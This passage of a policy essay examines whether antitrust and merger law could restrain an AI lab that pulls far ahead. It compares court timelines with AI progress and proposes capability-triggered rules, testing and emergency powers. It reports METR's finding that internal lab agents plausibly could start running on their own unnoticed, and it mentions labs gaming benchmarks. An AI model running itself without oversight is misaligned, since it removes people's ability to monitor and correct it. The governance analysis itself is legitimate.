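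The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened this protection in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local network with rivals, and a customer of one rival sued because Verizon had filled the rivals' orders late or not at all. The Court dismissed the antitrust claim, writing that charging monopoly prices is lawful in itself and that the chance to do so "induces risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth".

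*Trinko* also makes it hard to argue that a lab must share its best model. The Court had earlier held a ski company liable for ending a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival, but that company had previously cooperated by choice, and it refused to sell tickets to the rival even at the price it charged the public. Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals or sold the disputed services to the public. A lab that has only used its strongest model internally is in much the same position. Some lower courts have required monopolists to share an "essential facility" that nobody else can duplicate. However, *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that *Trinko* put the future of that doctrine in doubt.

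Hand was tougher on Alcoa. He accepted that a company may innocently gain a monopoly through skill, but he ruled against Alcoa partly because it kept building capacity ahead of demand, which left no room for newcomers. A lab that reserved years of chip production before it needed the chips would be acting similarly. In *American Tobacco*, the Supreme Court approved Hand's decision, and it has never overruled it, but after *Trinko* a judge would probably see the reservation as ordinary competition.

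Some conduct would still be clearly legally risky for the lab. Before 1912, Alcoa's contracts stopped power companies from supplying electricity to anyone else who wanted to make aluminium. If the leading lab made chip makers or power companies promise not to supply other labs, the government would have a much better case.

Even if a court finds a violation, the remedy might leave most of the company's lead intact. Suppose nine tenths of a lab's lead comes from its own research and one tenth from an exclusive chip contract. A court could cancel the contract but would have little reason to take away the rest. If it went further and made the lab share its model, it would reduce the lead by giving a possibly dangerous system to more companies.

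### European dominance law and merger control

European law is somewhat better suited to this problem. EU courts generally presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, while Hand doubted that 60 to 64 per cent was enough for a monopoly. Dominance is lawful in Europe too, but the treaty's examples of abuse include "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers". A customer or rival might argue that a lab does this by keeping its best model to itself.

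The EU can also sometimes make a company share something it has never sold. In *IMS Health*, a 2004 case about a format for organising German drug sales data, the European Court of Justice held that the market for the withheld input can be hypothetical. That removes one of the obstacles in *Trinko*. But the rival must show that it cannot do without the input, that it wants to offer a new product, and that the refusal would eliminate competition in the market it wants to enter. The dominant company can also offer an objective justification for refusing. A lab could say that its model was too dangerous to share, and the European Commission would need its own evaluators to check that claim.

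Merger control does not require proof of bad conduct in Europe or America. The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede competition, and companies generally cannot complete a large deal until it has finished its review. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, von Thun and Hanley (2024) want governments to strengthen these powers and use them in AI. Blocking a purchase could stop the leading lab from absorbing its closest rival or an important supplier. But merger control cannot stop a lab from getting ahead through its own research, because there is no merger to block.

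The EU's AI Act does not make up for the limits of antitrust law, because it bases duties on a system's risk, not its maker's market power, as Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* points out. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models also begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so most of them might not apply to a model used only inside an American lab.

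### Sixteen doublings

The Justice Department's case against Google over search took just over 58 months from the complaint to the ruling on remedies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. At that rate, the time horizon would double about 16 times during the Google case, growing by a factor of about 65,000.

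This comparison illustrates the relative speed of litigation and AI rather than forecasting progress, since nobody knows whether the trend will last five years. The exact rate hardly matters, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent however one treats uncertainty about human working times. That range gives 15 to 18 doublings during the litigation, and even if each doubling took a year, there would be nearly five.

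| Procedure | Time taken | Doublings, at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa case, complaint to ruling on monopoly | 95 months | 26 |
| Google search case, complaint to ruling on remedies | 58 months | 16 |
| European order suspending Broadcom's exclusive contracts | under 4 months | 1 |
| Usual American waiting period for a merger | 1 month | 0.3 |

The Alcoa case continued after Hand's ruling, and in 1957 the judge in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* noted that the parties had been litigating for over twenty years. By then the government had weakened Alcoa's monopoly by selling aluminium plants built during the Second World War to Reynolds and Kaiser.

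### Faster tools

The order against Broadcom, which makes chips for television boxes and modems, was an interim measure. The Commission can impose these before it finishes an investigation if competition faces serious and irreparable damage. It opened the Broadcom case in June 2019 and suspended the contracts that October, but this was its first such order in 18 years. American judges can also issue preliminary injunctions. In both systems, the authority must show early on that the company has probably broken the law, so these faster procedures do not help against a lab that has done nothing illegal.

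Governments could instead require labs to report large training runs and internal use. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A report on training runs alone would miss a lead that came from better algorithms. A more useful report would cover how much research a lab's internal models do, how much computing power they use, and how fast new models are improving on a fixed set of tests.

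Congress could also write rules that take effect when a lab reaches a certain capability. For example, once AI had doubled a lab's pace of progress, or its best internal model was six months ahead of any rival's, the lab might have to admit permanent evaluators, stop signing exclusive supply contracts and get approval for its next large training run. Such a rule would avoid the *Grinnell* problem, because nobody would have to prove that the lab got ahead improperly.

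Such a rule requires testing, because sales figures would not reveal a lead built on internal models. Testing is also feasible, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge. If evaluators gave every lab's newest internal model the same tests, they could also estimate how far apart the labs were. They should probably report the result to the government in confidence, since a rival that learned it was six months behind might race harder.

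Setting the threshold would be difficult. Anthropic's own safety policy sets one at a doubled pace of progress, which the company told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra thinks the company has already met it. But METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so a company trying to avoid the rule could argue that it was still below the threshold. Start-up founder Siméon Campos warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs could also game the benchmarks.

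Self-reporting will not solve this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. A better rule would apply the restrictions whenever a doubled pace was plausible and require the lab to prove it was below the threshold.

Emergency powers could be faster still, but they need a basis in law. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because Congress had not authorised the seizure. If Congress wants a president to be able to pause a lab's training runs in an emergency, it should authorise this in advance, with a short time limit and quick review by a judge.

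### Would a government restrain its own champion?

A national champion is a company that a government protects because its success serves the country's interests. Officials who fear that China will overtake the United States may see one American lab's large lead as good news. Restraining the lab could then look like helping China, especially if the armed forces already depend on its models.

Military objections can delay an antitrust case for decades, but a determined official can overcome them, as the American cases against AT&T show. The Justice Department sued to break up the company in 1949, but the Defense Department objected because AT&T did important military work, and a settlement in 1956 left AT&T intact. In 1981 the Defense Secretary urged the government to drop another case against AT&T, but the head of the antitrust division continued it, and AT&T agreed to a break-up the next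 year.

Security is another argument for restraining a dominant AI company. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that competition among American developers makes the country more resilient to economic disruption and technological surprise. The government also has more leverage when it can choose among suppliers. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). If Anthropic had been years ahead of its competitors, the department could hardly have walked away. But the department used its leverage against a company that had refused on safety grounds, so officials who can restrain a lab will not necessarily make it safer.

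Foreign regulators have less reason to protect a leading American company, but they also have less power over it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales for abusing a dominant position. Even the maximum fine would be small for a lab that earned little from sales because it used its best models for research.

If a lab's lead were too large for the government to constrain, a court order would work only if the lab's leaders chose to obey. They might obey out of respect for the law or because their staff insisted, but a court could not count on it. Antitrust enforcement therefore has to come earlier, while the lab still needs other people's chips, electricity, money and labour. AI could reduce the need for labour first, making it less likely that employees would refuse to help their company defy a judge. Computing power should remain a useful point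 of control for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so a judge could order the cloud companies to stop helping a lab that ignored an injunction. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's computers, so the nearest outsider a judge could turn to might be the electricity supplier.
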